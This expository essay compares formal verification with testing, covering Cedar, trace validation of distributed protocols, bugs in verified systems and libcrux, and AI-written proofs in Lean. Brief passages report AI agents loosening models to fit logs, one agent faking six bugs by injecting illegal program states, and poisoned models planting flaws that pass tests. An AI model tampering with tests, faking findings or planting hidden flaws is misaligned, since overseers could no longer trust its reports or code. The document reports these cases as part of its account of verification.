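Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may do what, such as "interns may not create lists". An application sends each request to the Cedar engine, which allows or denies it. The central rule is short:

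```python
def authorize(policies, request):
    hits = [p for p in policies if p.applies(request)]
    return (any(p.effect == "permit" for p in hits)
            and not any(p.effect == "forbid" for p in hits))
```

Amazon first wrote a model of the engine in Dafny and later replaced it with one in Lean. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) count 1,673 lines in the Lean model and 11,579 in the Rust code for the same components in *How We Built Cedar*. They proved, for example, that Cedar denies a request whenever a "forbid" rule applies, and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

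The hardest theorem proved about Cedar concerns the validator, which checks rules before anyone uses them. Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error when it runs, so a "forbid" rule with a misspelled attribute may have no effect, and Cedar may allow a request that the rule was meant to stop. The theorem guarantees that rules the validator accepts never cause such type errors.

No proof connects the model to the Rust code. Instead, Amazon runs random tests on both every day, with six hours for each property it tests. Altogether, the team found 25 bugs:

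| Method | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 | The validator ran forever on some rules |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | The two measured the length of a string differently |
| Testing properties of the Rust code alone | 11 | The program that tidies the layout of rules deleted comments |

The string bug came from an unclear requirement. An "é" typed as an "e" followed by a combining accent is one character to a reader, two characters in the Unicode standard and three bytes in memory. The team dropped the feature because it confused users. Another difference came from an error in the model, which rejected `::`, a valid internet address.

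The totals of 4 and 21 don't show that testing is the better method. Eight of the bugs found by testing were in the parser and the layout program, which have no model. Another three were in the validator, and tests found them before the team finished the proof that would have covered it. The team found the endless loop only when it tried to prove that the validator always finishes. The tests had almost no chance of generating a rule that triggered the loop.

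Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs, including this one, that the tests missed:

- Three were in functions that the tests never called.
- Three needed malformed text, which the tests did not generate systematically.
- Three needed valid-looking inputs that the tests happened not to produce.

Tests can run every line of code and still leave such gaps. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were simply "true" or "false", which exercised little of the engine. The team added another generator, which lowered this share to 9.7%.

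In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues judged that tools for verifying Rust, including Aeneas, could not yet handle the engine. Ho and colleagues have since used Aeneas for SymCrypt.

### Checking the logs of a running system

Comparing outputs works less well for a protocol between several machines, because the outcome depends on the timing of messages and failures as well as on the requests. *Trace validation* records what a running system did and checks whether an abstract state machine could have done the same. Suppose that IronFleet's lock service produces this log:

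1. A sends B the lock for epoch 1.
2. B announces that it has the lock for epoch 1.
3. C announces that it has the lock for epoch 1.

The abstract hosts can grant the lock to B, and B can accept it, which matches the first two lines of the log. No step matches the third line because no host sent the lock to C, so the checker rejects the log.

Real logs are incomplete. For example, no machine records when the network loses a message, so the checker has to consider possible losses at every point. It can accept the log as soon as it finds one run of the model that matches.

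*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a Microsoft system that keeps tamper-proof records on several machines. The machines agree on the order of requests using a modified version of Raft, a protocol that decides by majority vote, as Paxos does. Howard and colleagues wrote the abstract state machine in TLA+, a language Lamport designed for this purpose. The TLC tool can explore the state machine's reachable states exhaustively or by random simulation.

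They added 15 logging statements to the system and collected logs by running its tests. Making most of the logs match the specification took about two engineer-months, much of it spent improving TLC and working out whether the code or the specification was wrong. One improvement made TLC follow a single possible run as far as it could before trying another. This cut the time to check a log against a related specification from about an hour to less than a second.

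One mismatch concerned a leader's record of how much each follower had stored. The code could lower this number after a follower refused a message, but the specification left it unchanged. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code, and a simulation then found a 34-state run that violated one of the main correctness properties. The team turned this run into a test, which confirmed that the real code had the bug.

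Another bug could delete entries that the machines had already agreed to keep. An existing test already triggered it, but the test's checks were too weak to detect it. The same test's log failed validation because TLC checks every recorded step. The work uncovered six serious bugs in total in the protocol and its code, all before they affected customers.

By 2026, AI agents could do most of this work. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write a TLA+ model of existing code, add the logging, check the logs and reproduce suspected bugs in the real program. The agents found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the researchers reported. Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57.

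Agents tend to loosen a model until it matches the logs. In one model, a follower overwrote the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The model matched every recorded log, but it allowed a delayed message to delete an entry that the machines had already committed. Specula therefore also has TLC check that the model satisfies the protocol's invariants, and this check exposed the error.

These projects check logs from tests, and Howard and colleagues remove the logging from the version customers use. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) applies the method to live systems running under Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines.

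### Raft: a verified design and unverified code

Raft's main invariant is that no two machines ever carry out different commands at the same position in the log. Researchers have a machine-checked proof that the design has this property, but most programs that implement Raft have no proof connecting them to the design.

In 2026, Lim and colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells a testing platform, reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. In their test, a client sends random bytes to three machines, and each machine computes a running checksum of the commands it has carried out. The checksums must agree after the same number of commands, so the test needs no separate model. In one run they agreed after 243 commands, but then one machine carried out a different 244th command from the other two. Disturbing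 the network was enough to cause such failures.

The worst bug in HashiCorp Raft came from an optimization. Raft numbers its periods of leadership, called *terms*, much as the lock service numbers its epochs. One thread handles nearly all of a machine's work, but a second thread handles *heartbeats*, the short messages by which a leader shows that it is still active. The bug can occur like this:

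1. A is the leader for term 5. B has just become the leader for term 6, but A doesn't know this yet.
2. A client sends A the command X, and A's main thread prepares to add it to the log.
3. B's heartbeat arrives, and A's second thread raises A's term to 6.
4. A's main thread labels X with term 6 and sends it to the other machines.
5. B puts a different command, Y, at the same position, also with term 6.

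Raft's machines assume that two entries with the same position and term are identical, so they do not notice that X and Y differ.

The verified design treats a machine's response to each message as a single step. IronFleet's developers had to prove that their code could be treated this way, and the proof would have failed for a host whose term could change halfway through a step. The other two bugs that Lim and colleagues describe were in features that the TLA+ specification of Raft does not cover. In one, a follower kept rejecting new entries because its log still held outdated ones, and the leader responded each time by sending a full copy of its state, so neither made progress. The other could make a leader refuse all requests until someone restarted it.

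Antithesis has a commercial interest in these findings, and Lim and colleagues have so far published details only for HashiCorp Raft. But Cheng and colleagues independently found 68 bugs in 15 Raft libraries, at least one in each, although not all of the bugs violate the main invariant. Lim concludes that formal methods alone cannot ensure that software works, because they verify the model and not the implementation. That is true of Raft's proofs, but a refinement proof like IronFleet's also covers the implementation.

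### What tests miss and what they reach

If a bug affects one input in a billion, ten million random tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. When all ten million tests pass, we can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10 million. At the 50 million requests a second that Amazon reported for X25519, the program could still fail 15 times a second. This estimate assumes that customers' inputs resemble the test inputs.

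The estimate doesn't apply if an attacker chooses the inputs. An authorization engine that allowed every request containing one particular 16-byte string would pass any practical number of random tests, but would let in anyone who knew the string. Testing tools can steer towards code that has not yet run, as Cedar's does, which makes hidden cases easier to find but doesn't guarantee finding them.

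Tests also lose much of their value if someone has tuned the program to pass them. Four of the five best entries in the matrix competition recognized how the test generator built its matrices. Fresh random inputs from the same generator don't solve this problem. AI agents may also tamper with the test. When Cheng and colleagues ran Specula with a weaker language model, it faked six bugs by putting illegal states into the running program. A proof covers every permitted input, so recognizing some of them doesn't help an incorrect program pass.

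Tests can run the compiled program together with the libraries, operating system and hardware that a proof usually assumes to be correct. Erbsen and colleagues, for example, found the miscompiled P-256 code by running it. Comparing Cedar with its model exposed a bug in an outside package that reads internet addresses, which the team then replaced. Later sections cover bugs that testers found in and around the verified compiler CompCert and the compression library lean-zip.

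A test checks only the code it runs. ShardStore's random tests use a disk simulated in memory, so they cannot reveal faults in the code that controls real disks. To find those faults and to check speed, Amazon relies on other methods, such as load tests and releasing new versions to a few machines at a time.

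## Is a reviewer who reads only the top layer protected?

A reviewer who has read the 85 lines of IronRSL's state machine and agrees with all of them need not read the thousands of lines below, as long as the proof is sound and covers the program that runs. In that case, no input or order of messages can make the code do something the state machine forbids.

People can also check a text of that size. A code reviewer has to spot an overflow or a badly parsed packet among hundreds of correct lines, while a reader of the state machine only has to decide whether she wants a service that behaves like one machine. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) add that one mistake is enough to make ordinary code fail, but a verified component can fail only if its developers make two matching mistakes, one in the code and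 one in the specification or the verifier that lets exactly that error through.

A proof connects the top layer to a particular piece of code under certain assumptions, and a reviewer who reads only the top layer relies on all of those assumptions. The IronFleet and seL4 developers have each published theirs.

### What IronFleet's and seL4's developers ask people to trust

For IronFleet, Hawblitzel and colleagues tell users to read three things:

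- the specification;
- the statement of the final theorem, though not its proof. If every host runs the start-up code and then repeats the step function forever, the run of the whole system corresponds to a run of the specification;
- the main routine, to see that each host really does this.

In Python, the main routine would be:

```python
def main():
    s = impl_init()
    while True:
        before = journal()
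        s, events = impl_next(s)
        assert journal() == before + events
        assert allowed_order(events)
```

`journal` lists everything the host has sent and received, and exists only for the proof. The first assertion rules out network traffic that `impl_next` does not report, and the second enforces the rule that a host receives before it sends. Dafny proves both before the program runs. If a programmer started another thread here that sent its own packets, the theorem would no longer describe the program.

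The statement of the theorem matters as much as the state machine. If the lock service's `spec_relation` checked that a lock message's epoch number lies within the history but not who sent the message, the proof would still succeed with the same state machine, but two hosts could announce the lock for the same epoch.

Hawblitzel and colleagues also list what they assume without proof. Dafny has no networking, so they added operations for setting up a connection, sending and receiving, and wrote a specification for them that users have to trust. They assume that the network does not alter packets and that the sender's address on each packet is genuine. An attacker who forged a transfer message could give the lock to a second host without contradicting any theorem.

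seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a longer list, because a kernel works directly with the hardware:

- *Assembly*: about 340 lines on ARM, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- *Boot code*: about 1,200 lines that bring the kernel into its starting state. The proof begins after they have run.
- *Caches and address translation*: the processor keeps copies of recently used data and of recently used translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. The kernel has to clear these copies at the right moments, and the proof assumes that it does. If it took a page of memory away from a program but left the old translation in place, the program could go on using the page.
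- *Virtual memory*: the kernel's own reads and writes go through address translation too. The proof treats them as ordinary memory accesses, which is correct under certain conditions. The team proved that the kernel meets the conditions it identified, but no tool checks that it identified them all.
- *Direct memory access*: a device such as a network card can write to memory without going through the processor, and could overwrite the kernel. Someone has to verify the driver of any such device.
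- *Side channels*: the confidentiality proof leaves out timing.

The seL4 developers also assume that logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but they consider the listed assumptions "much more likely to cause problems". They see the list as an advantage because people have to trust only a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. Some items are harder to check than others. One person can read the 340 lines of assembly, but few people know exactly how a chip manages its caches. Someone who reads only the abstract specification would not learn that the list exists.

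### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in IronRSL and two systems with proofs in Coq. These were Verdi's implementation of Raft and Chapar, a key-value store designed never to show a client an effect without its cause.

They read the code for hidden assumptions and wrote tests to find out whether these were true. They also built a tool that repeats and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and makes calls to the operating system fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it, and they did the same with known bugs from unverified systems. They searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols and spent more than eight months in the process. The result was 16 bugs:

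| System | Protocol | Specification | Verification tools | Shim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Nine of the eleven shim bugs could crash or hang a server. Verdi's shim separated commands with newlines but did not mark newlines inside a client's data, so a client that asked for a key with a newline in its name could make the server run two commands. The server sent two replies where the client expected one, and each later request received the reply to the previous one. Verdi's shim also deleted the old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. Chapar's proof assumed a network that neither loses nor repeats packets, but its shim used UDP, which can do both. A repeated packet could overwrite a newer value with an old one.

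One of the Verdi bugs appeared in code that Coq generated from the verified program. A function collects the log entries that a lagging replica needs by calling itself once per entry. When a replica was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function computes the right list, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The tool bugs could have made IronFleet's proofs worthless. Its build tool searched Dafny's output for the line that counts errors and stopped reading there. If the SMT solver crashed, the crash message came after that line, so the tool missed it and reported success. IronFleet's package also combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, which made the solver crash. On a machine where this happened, every program passed without warning, including one that asserted `false`.

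IronFleet's specification bug concerned repeated requests. Suppose a client asks a counter to add 1, the reply gets lost, and the client asks again. IronRSL detects the repeat and adds 1 only once, but its specification also allows adding 2. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this check, and the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this, that linearizability as they understand it does not cover repeated requests, and that the replicated program could filter them. They added a comment to the specification. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications usually expect this protection. They admit that they did not notice the gap at first, so even experts looking for mistakes can read a short specification and assume a guarantee that it lacks.

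For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs that users reported within a year in four mature unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, since these systems have far more features and users than research prototypes. But the sample suggests that verifying a protocol removes a serious but small class of bugs, about 2% of the reports. Another 46 bugs concerned communication, logging and recovery, which Verdi leaves to its shim.

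The researchers did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers, so finding none there is weak evidence that there are none. The bugs they found were in a few hundred lines at the edge of the verified code. MIT's class notes on this work, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, give similar examples from other projects. The unverified part of FSCQ, a verified file system, called the wrong Coq-generated function. The theorem about Netcore, a system for programming networks, does not cover output packets.

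### The records of CompCert and HACL*

CompCert is one of the most thoroughly tested verified programs. Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs and compares how different compilers handle them. According to Fonseca and colleagues, it found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, 11 of them in CompCert. Some of these made CompCert silently produce wrong code, but those bugs were in parts without a proof. According to the testers' summary, quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), all the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage, which does most of the optimizing, and CompCert had none there. By early 2011, six years of processor time on testing had found no case of CompCert's development version producing wrong code.

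A reply from CompCert's side to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* reports that after CompCert gained 64-bit integers, Csmith found cases that CompCert's developers had forgotten and that made the compiler stop with an internal error. This does not contradict the theorem, because the compiler produced no wrong code, but it leaves the user without a program.

HACL\* has been in use since 2017. Bhargavan reports that its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the handwritten C, for instance in code that handles byte order. These bugs appeared on machines that the project did not test. He adds that large verified components have stayed free of bugs. Bhargavan is himself a developer of HACL\*, and he does not give a total number of bugs.

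### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a cryptographic library from Cryspen, the company that Bhargavan co-founded. Its developers write most new algorithms in Rust, and a tool called hax translates them into F\* for the proofs. Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* describes the arithmetic, the transform, the conversion to and from bytes and the high-level algorithms for ML-KEM as formally verified, and refers readers to a separate file for details.

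In December 2025, an advisory reviewed by GitHub (2025) described a serious bug in libcrux. On processors without a certain Arm instruction, the library used unverified replacement code that passed the wrong arguments, which corrupted SHA-3 and the keys and signatures that depend on it. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026), a firm that audits cryptographic software, published more bugs and objected to the phrase "highest level of assurance". In *Verification Theatre*, which calls libcrux's developer "CE Labs", the firm's researcher Nadim Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

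One of the nine was a 32-bit message counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Each message encrypted with the same key needs its own number, and reusing one can let an attacker forge messages. Another was in the code that verifies ML-DSA signatures. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) explains that the standard limits the size of the numbers in a signature, to below 130,994 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. The code compared them with 262,066, but the format cannot hold anything above 131,072, so the check never rejected a signature. Honest signers stay within the limit, but libcrux would have accepted signatures that other programs refuse. Cryspen fixed this in March.

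Bhargavan replied to the early findings on 12 February. He wrote that a library can use formal verification and still have bugs, that libcrux's guarantees cover only its verified modules, and that the project documents which modules those are. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* then described three such bugs, and a fourth followed a few days later.

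The clearest one concerns a step in which ML-KEM stretches a d-bit number x back to the range up to 3,328. The standard requires 3,329x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division this way by adding half the divisor first:

```python
def decompress_standard(x, d):
    return (x * 3329 + 2**(d - 1)) // 2**d

def decompress_libcrux_spec(x, d):
    return (x * 3329 + 1664) // 2**d
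```

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It belongs in the opposite step, which divides by 3,329, but the libcrux specification used it in both. For x = 0 and d = 1, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software says that the specification and the standard disagree on every input. This is true for 1-, 4-, 5- and 10-bit numbers, but for 11-bit numbers they disagree on 640 of 2,048 inputs.

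The other three were also mistakes in the formal text:

- The specification of encryption added a polynomial in transformed form to others in ordinary form, without converting it back first.
- A lemma claimed that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into one bit.
- The model of an Intel instruction for ML-DSA multiplied x by x instead of x by y.

In all four cases the Rust code was correct. An attempt to prove it against the wrong decompression formula would have failed and exposed the mistake, but the build *admitted* the module concerned, meaning that F\* accepted its statements without proof. The build also skipped slow modules by default, including the one with the lemma about 12-bit numbers, although Cryspen's status table listed that module's correctness as verified. The wrong definition of multiplication went unnoticed because the developers had hidden it from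 the solver and supplied axioms describing a correct multiplication. Axioms that contradict a definition could in principle make a false theorem provable, but Symbolic Software gives no example of wrong code that passed this way.

The two sides use "verified code" differently. Kobeissi's list contains no counterexample to Bhargavan's claim if the term means running code whose proof F\* has checked, but it contains four if the term includes the specifications and everything that the documentation called verified. Bhargavan also wrote that every change has to pass verification of all the code before the project accepts it, but Symbolic Software found no configuration in the repository that turned on the proofs of the slow modules.

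The dispute also extended to their conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work with the company constructively, and an advisory in GitHub's database credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs. Flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, says that Cryspen filed its own advisories in March with the severity ratings he had proposed, and quotes Bhargavan as saying "we did not do great with these advisories".

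An outsider's test supports the view that the ML-KEM code itself is right. *Roughly one in twelve* (bshastry, 2026) compared five ML-KEM libraries in about 181 million calls, and libcrux never differed from the others, though the test would miss a mistake that all five share. bshastry also notes that libcrux's proofs cover the Rust code, while Signal uses C that other tools generate from it. Translators can introduce differences as well. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five purpose-written programs that pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning but contain a security flaw that the F\* version does not show.

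### A faulty reference for SHA-3

A reference implementation can be wrong even if the algorithm's designers wrote it. *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms*, by Mouha and Celi, describes a flaw in code released by the designers of SHA-3. The flaw had been there since January 2011 and had spread to Python and PHP, which used the same code.

The flaw was in the code that accepts a message in several pieces. This code added two lengths in 32 bits, so if one byte was waiting and 4,294,967,295 more arrived, the sum wrapped round to 0. The program then treated the data as if it fit into a block of fewer than 200 bytes, and wrote about four gigabytes over the memory after it. An attacker could use this to run their own code.

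Nobody reported the mistake for more than ten years, although the code was public and widely copied. Mouha explains in *CVE-2022-37454* that he and his colleagues found it with KLEE, which runs a program on symbols, as SAW does, and asks a solver for inputs that make it fail. In 2018, Mouha and other colleagues had already found bugs in 41 of the 86 reference implementations from the competition that chose SHA-3.

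A proof that a faster program refines this code would not have helped. Writing outside an array is undefined behaviour in C, so the faster program could do anything with such messages and still count as a refinement. The standard defines SHA-3 on strings of bits and has no buffers, so a specification that follows it closely, like SymCrypt's 140 lines of Lean, cannot contain this mistake.

### Which failures reading can reveal

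These cases fall into six kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | Can someone who reads only the top layer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong top layer | libcrux's decompression formula | Yes, if she knows the right formula |
| Weak linking statement | Netcore's theorem, which leaves out output packets | No, she has to read the theorem too |
| Unverified neighbour | Newlines in Verdi's shim | No |
| Faulty trusted base | IronFleet's build tool, which missed the solver's crash | No |
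| Property out of scope | Verdi's stack overflow | She can notice that the text never mentions memory |
| Proof not run on the shipped code | The modules that libcrux's build skipped | No |

Reading the specifications could have revealed two of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found: IronFleet's gap about repeated requests, and a check in one of Chapar's client programs that could never fail. It could also have revealed two of Kobeissi's 13, the decompression formula and the missing conversion in the encryption. The lemma about 12-bit numbers is in a middle layer, which readers may skip when somebody has checked the proofs. The faulty multiplication is in the model of the processor.

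That makes four out of 29. The figure doesn't show how often verified software fails, because the researchers concentrated on the places where proofs end. It also leaves out the errors that proofs remove before release, such as the 144 in seL4's C code.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who wants to rely on a short specification can ask its developers for the following:

- *The final theorem, with every definition it uses.* This shows what connects the top layer to the code, and whether the connection covers everything that a user can observe.
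- *A list of what has no proof*, with sizes, like seL4's. It should name the functions that users call. For libcrux's ML-DSA, it would have included the one that verifies signatures.
- *The output of a complete proof run on the version that users receive*, with every axiom and every admitted statement. Someone should also plant an error. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests that make verification fail on purpose, and if the build still reports success, its earlier successes mean nothing.
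- *Tests of the unproved code on every platform it ships for.* libcrux's replacement code and HACL\*'s C code failed on machines that their developers had not tried. The toolkit of Fonseca and colleagues, which tests only the trusted parts, detects 13 of their 16 bugs.
- *Evidence about the specification itself*, such as theorems about it, or a check that the proof fails when someone changes it.

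In the three distributed systems, the code around the proofs was only a few hundred lines, so a reviewer could read that as well. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in AWS's verified library as in libcrux. He reports that the two projects differ in how systematically they document what they have proved, whether they rerun the proofs automatically, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs don't cover.

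## Does the method suit optimized code written by AI?

AI systems now write code faster than people can read it. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, proposes that people read only a simple version of each program. A programmer and an AI system write that version together, then the AI system writes an efficient one and proves the two equivalent. De Moura recommends this to anyone who finds specifications hard to write, because "an inefficient program that is obviously correct can serve as its own specification". He is the chief architect of the proof checker Lean and has a stake in the idea, though it would work with other proof checkers too.

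A small example comes from Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*. In Python, their reference and their fast program would be:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    divisors = [d for d in range(1, n + 1) if n % d == 0]
    return n > 1 and len(divisors) == 2

def is_not_prime(n):
    if n <= 1:
        return True
    found, i = False, 2
    while i * i <= n:
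        if n % i == 0:
            found = True
        i += 1
    return found
```

For the prime 1,000,003, the first program does 1,000,003 divisions and the second does 999. The proof has to show that the second returns `True` exactly when the first returns `False`. The verifier split this into 15 conditions and proved 14 of them automatically. The last condition is that if n = a × b, the smaller of a and b is at most √n, which is why the loop can stop at the square root. A person or an AI system can prove this condition, and a reader who knows what a prime is needs to read only the first program.

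A model can make thousands of failed attempts while searching for a fast version, as long as a machine rejects the failures. Nobody has to understand the version it finds, which helps because heavily optimized code is hard to read. The method can also catch sabotage. De Moura points out that an attacker who tampers with a model's training data could make it plant flaws that pass a known test suite. An equivalence proof cannot succeed if such a flaw changes the output on even one input, unless the model has planted the same flaw in the simple version.

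### lean-zip

De Moura's main example is a version of zlib, a C library that countless programs use to compress data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit organization that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little human guidance. Claude is a general-purpose model without special training in proofs. The work on the new library, lean-zip, had four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the algorithm at its core.
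2. This version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated and proved theorems about it.
4. Claude writes an optimized version and proves it equivalent to the readable one.

In February 2026 the fourth step was still under way, and de Moura gave no speeds. The Lean project's June slides include the main theorem from the third step but no mention of the optimized version. lean-zip is therefore good evidence that agents can write a readable reference and prove theorems about it, but not yet evidence for the part of the proposal that concerns fast code.

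The main theorem is that

```python
decompress(compress(data, level)) == data
```

for every compression level and all data shorter than 2^30 bytes, about a gigabyte. The size limit has nothing to do with compression. Lean accepts an ordinary recursive function only if it certainly ends, and programmers often ensure this by giving the function a budget of steps, called *fuel*. The prover then has to show that the fuel never runs out, and Claude chose a limit on the data that made this possible. In the June version, the caller gives the decompressor a maximum output size, and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

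A compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged would satisfy this theorem. The theorem also covers the decompressor only on data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so a user who receives files from strangers needs more than this theorem. The tests in the second step provide some evidence about files from other programs, and lean-zip has further theorems about parts of the format.

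*Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, a set of slides from March 2026, describes a smaller project in which AI agents finished correctness proofs for optimizations. The agents defined a small programming language, wrote an interpreter for it and proved that the interpreter agrees with the definition in both directions. They also wrote five optimization passes, one of which works out constant expressions in advance. The theorem for each pass is that if the original program finishes with a certain result, so does the optimized one. This is the reverse of refinement, because it shows that the optimized program can do what the original does. The two are equivalent for a deterministic program that finishes. If the original fails or runs forever, the theorem does not constrain the optimized program.

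### 105 million attempts to break it

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan (2026) had another Claude agent attack lean-zip. He first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library, so that the agent would not learn that the code had proofs and give up early. For about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 *fuzzers*, which run a program on constantly varied inputs and record any crash. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

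In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory error in lean-zip's own code. They did find two faults around the verified part:

- *Lean's runtime.* The function that reserves memory for an array adds 24 bytes of bookkeeping to the requested size, in 64-bit arithmetic. If the requested size is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and may read far more data into them. A ZIP file of 156 bytes that claims to hold 2^64 − 1 bytes can trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had the fault, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan wrote.
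- *The archive reader.* This module takes the size of the compressed data from the ZIP file's header and requests that much memory, without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file that claimed several exabytes made the program crash. The module has no theorems.

The first fault is the same kind of mistake as the one in the SHA-3 reference code. No theorem about lean-zip could have ruled it out, because it is in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. The proofs did not cover the second fault because nobody had specified what the archive reader should do with a false size.

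The clean result for the rest is partly due to Lean itself. Lean requires a proof or a run-time check for ordinary array accesses, so even the archive reader, which had no theorems, had no memory errors of its own. Fuzzers of this kind look for crashes and memory errors, and provide little evidence about wrong output, which is what lean-zip's theorems are about.

### How often models succeed

In early 2026, models rarely managed to prove a demanding program correct in Lean. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, asked them to write 77 textbook algorithms, such as balanced search trees and maximum flow, and to prove them against specifications that experts had written. Li, Shui and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, later gave the same tasks to newer models:

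| Model | Working method | Tasks solved in Lean, out of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Up to 15 rounds of repair | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Up to 8 rounds of repair | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 | Claude Code | 69 each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 | MAESTRO | 70 |
| The four models in the two rows above GPT-5.4 | MAESTRO | 75 or 76 |

The first two rows come from Zhao and colleagues, whose models worked under tighter limits, so the table overstates how much the models themselves improved. Better tools account for part of the gain. In MAESTRO, one agent oversees the whole proof while others work on its parts and report why they failed. If a part is false because the program is wrong, the overseeing agent sends a Lean-checked counterexample to the agent that wrote the code.

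This happened with push–relabel, an algorithm that computes how much can flow through a network of pipes. The specification treats a pipe listed twice differently than textbooks do. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both began with the textbook algorithm, which passed every test that another agent had devised. Parts of the proof were then hard to complete, and an agent found a network on which the code violated the specification. Opus 5's repaired program has a complete proof.

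All four models solved all 189 tasks in the older benchmark Verina when run in Claude Code or Codex, so it no longer distinguishes between them. But Feng and colleagues found that about 10% of the expert-supplied specifications in Verina and a similar benchmark, CLEVER, were too loose or wrong. Unless someone corrected these specifications before the newer tests, some of the models' solutions may be incorrect.

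Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) report in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* that they verified 37 algorithms from research papers with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, many in a few hours or days. One algorithm tests whether a graph stays connected after any two of its nodes are removed, a notoriously intricate problem. People reviewed the specifications and sometimes suggested proof ideas. The researchers excluded memory management and low-level optimization, which make fast code hard to verify.

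Evidence about real systems code is more mixed. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) built a benchmark from the verification of a Rust library for the curve behind X25519, and calls the first results weak. Microsoft's SymCrypt is a success. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, and the verified Rust ran ML-KEM faster than the library's older C. According to Lean's slides, engineers keep adding optimizations for particular processors and the proofs adapt. Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, says in the slides, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." But people wrote SymCrypt's fast code, whereas de Moura wants the AI system to write both the code and the proofs.

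Proofs about small pieces of code are already cheap. Trivet's proofs for LLVM optimizations and the C-to-Rust proofs of Kim and colleagues cost less than $3 each on average. Larger proofs still take human time. According to Lean's slides, a 39,000-line proof about the part of the Move language that checks references took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

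Zhao et al. and Li et al. counted proofs but did not time the programs, while Wei et al., who built SuperCoder, timed the programs but had no proofs. The proposal needs both proofs and timings for the same code, and SymCrypt is the closest example.

### What happens to the proof when the code changes

Optimized code changes often, so a proof that breaks with each edit could cost more than it saves. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, made 458 small changes to Verina's programs and had Lean confirm that each one preserved the program's behaviour. They then tried the old proofs on the new programs. One kind of change moves code into a helper function:

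```python
def last_digit(n):
    return n % 10
```

becomes

```python
def helper(n):
    return n % 10

def last_digit(n):
    return helper(n)
```

The two versions do the same thing, but many proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its text and then simplifying. After the change, that text is only a call to `helper`, so there is nothing to simplify. When Mandiga and Li moved a whole function body or one branch of it into a helper function, 4.3% of the proofs by Verina's developers still worked without changes. For proofs by three specialized AI models, the figure ranged from 13.3% to 26.8%.

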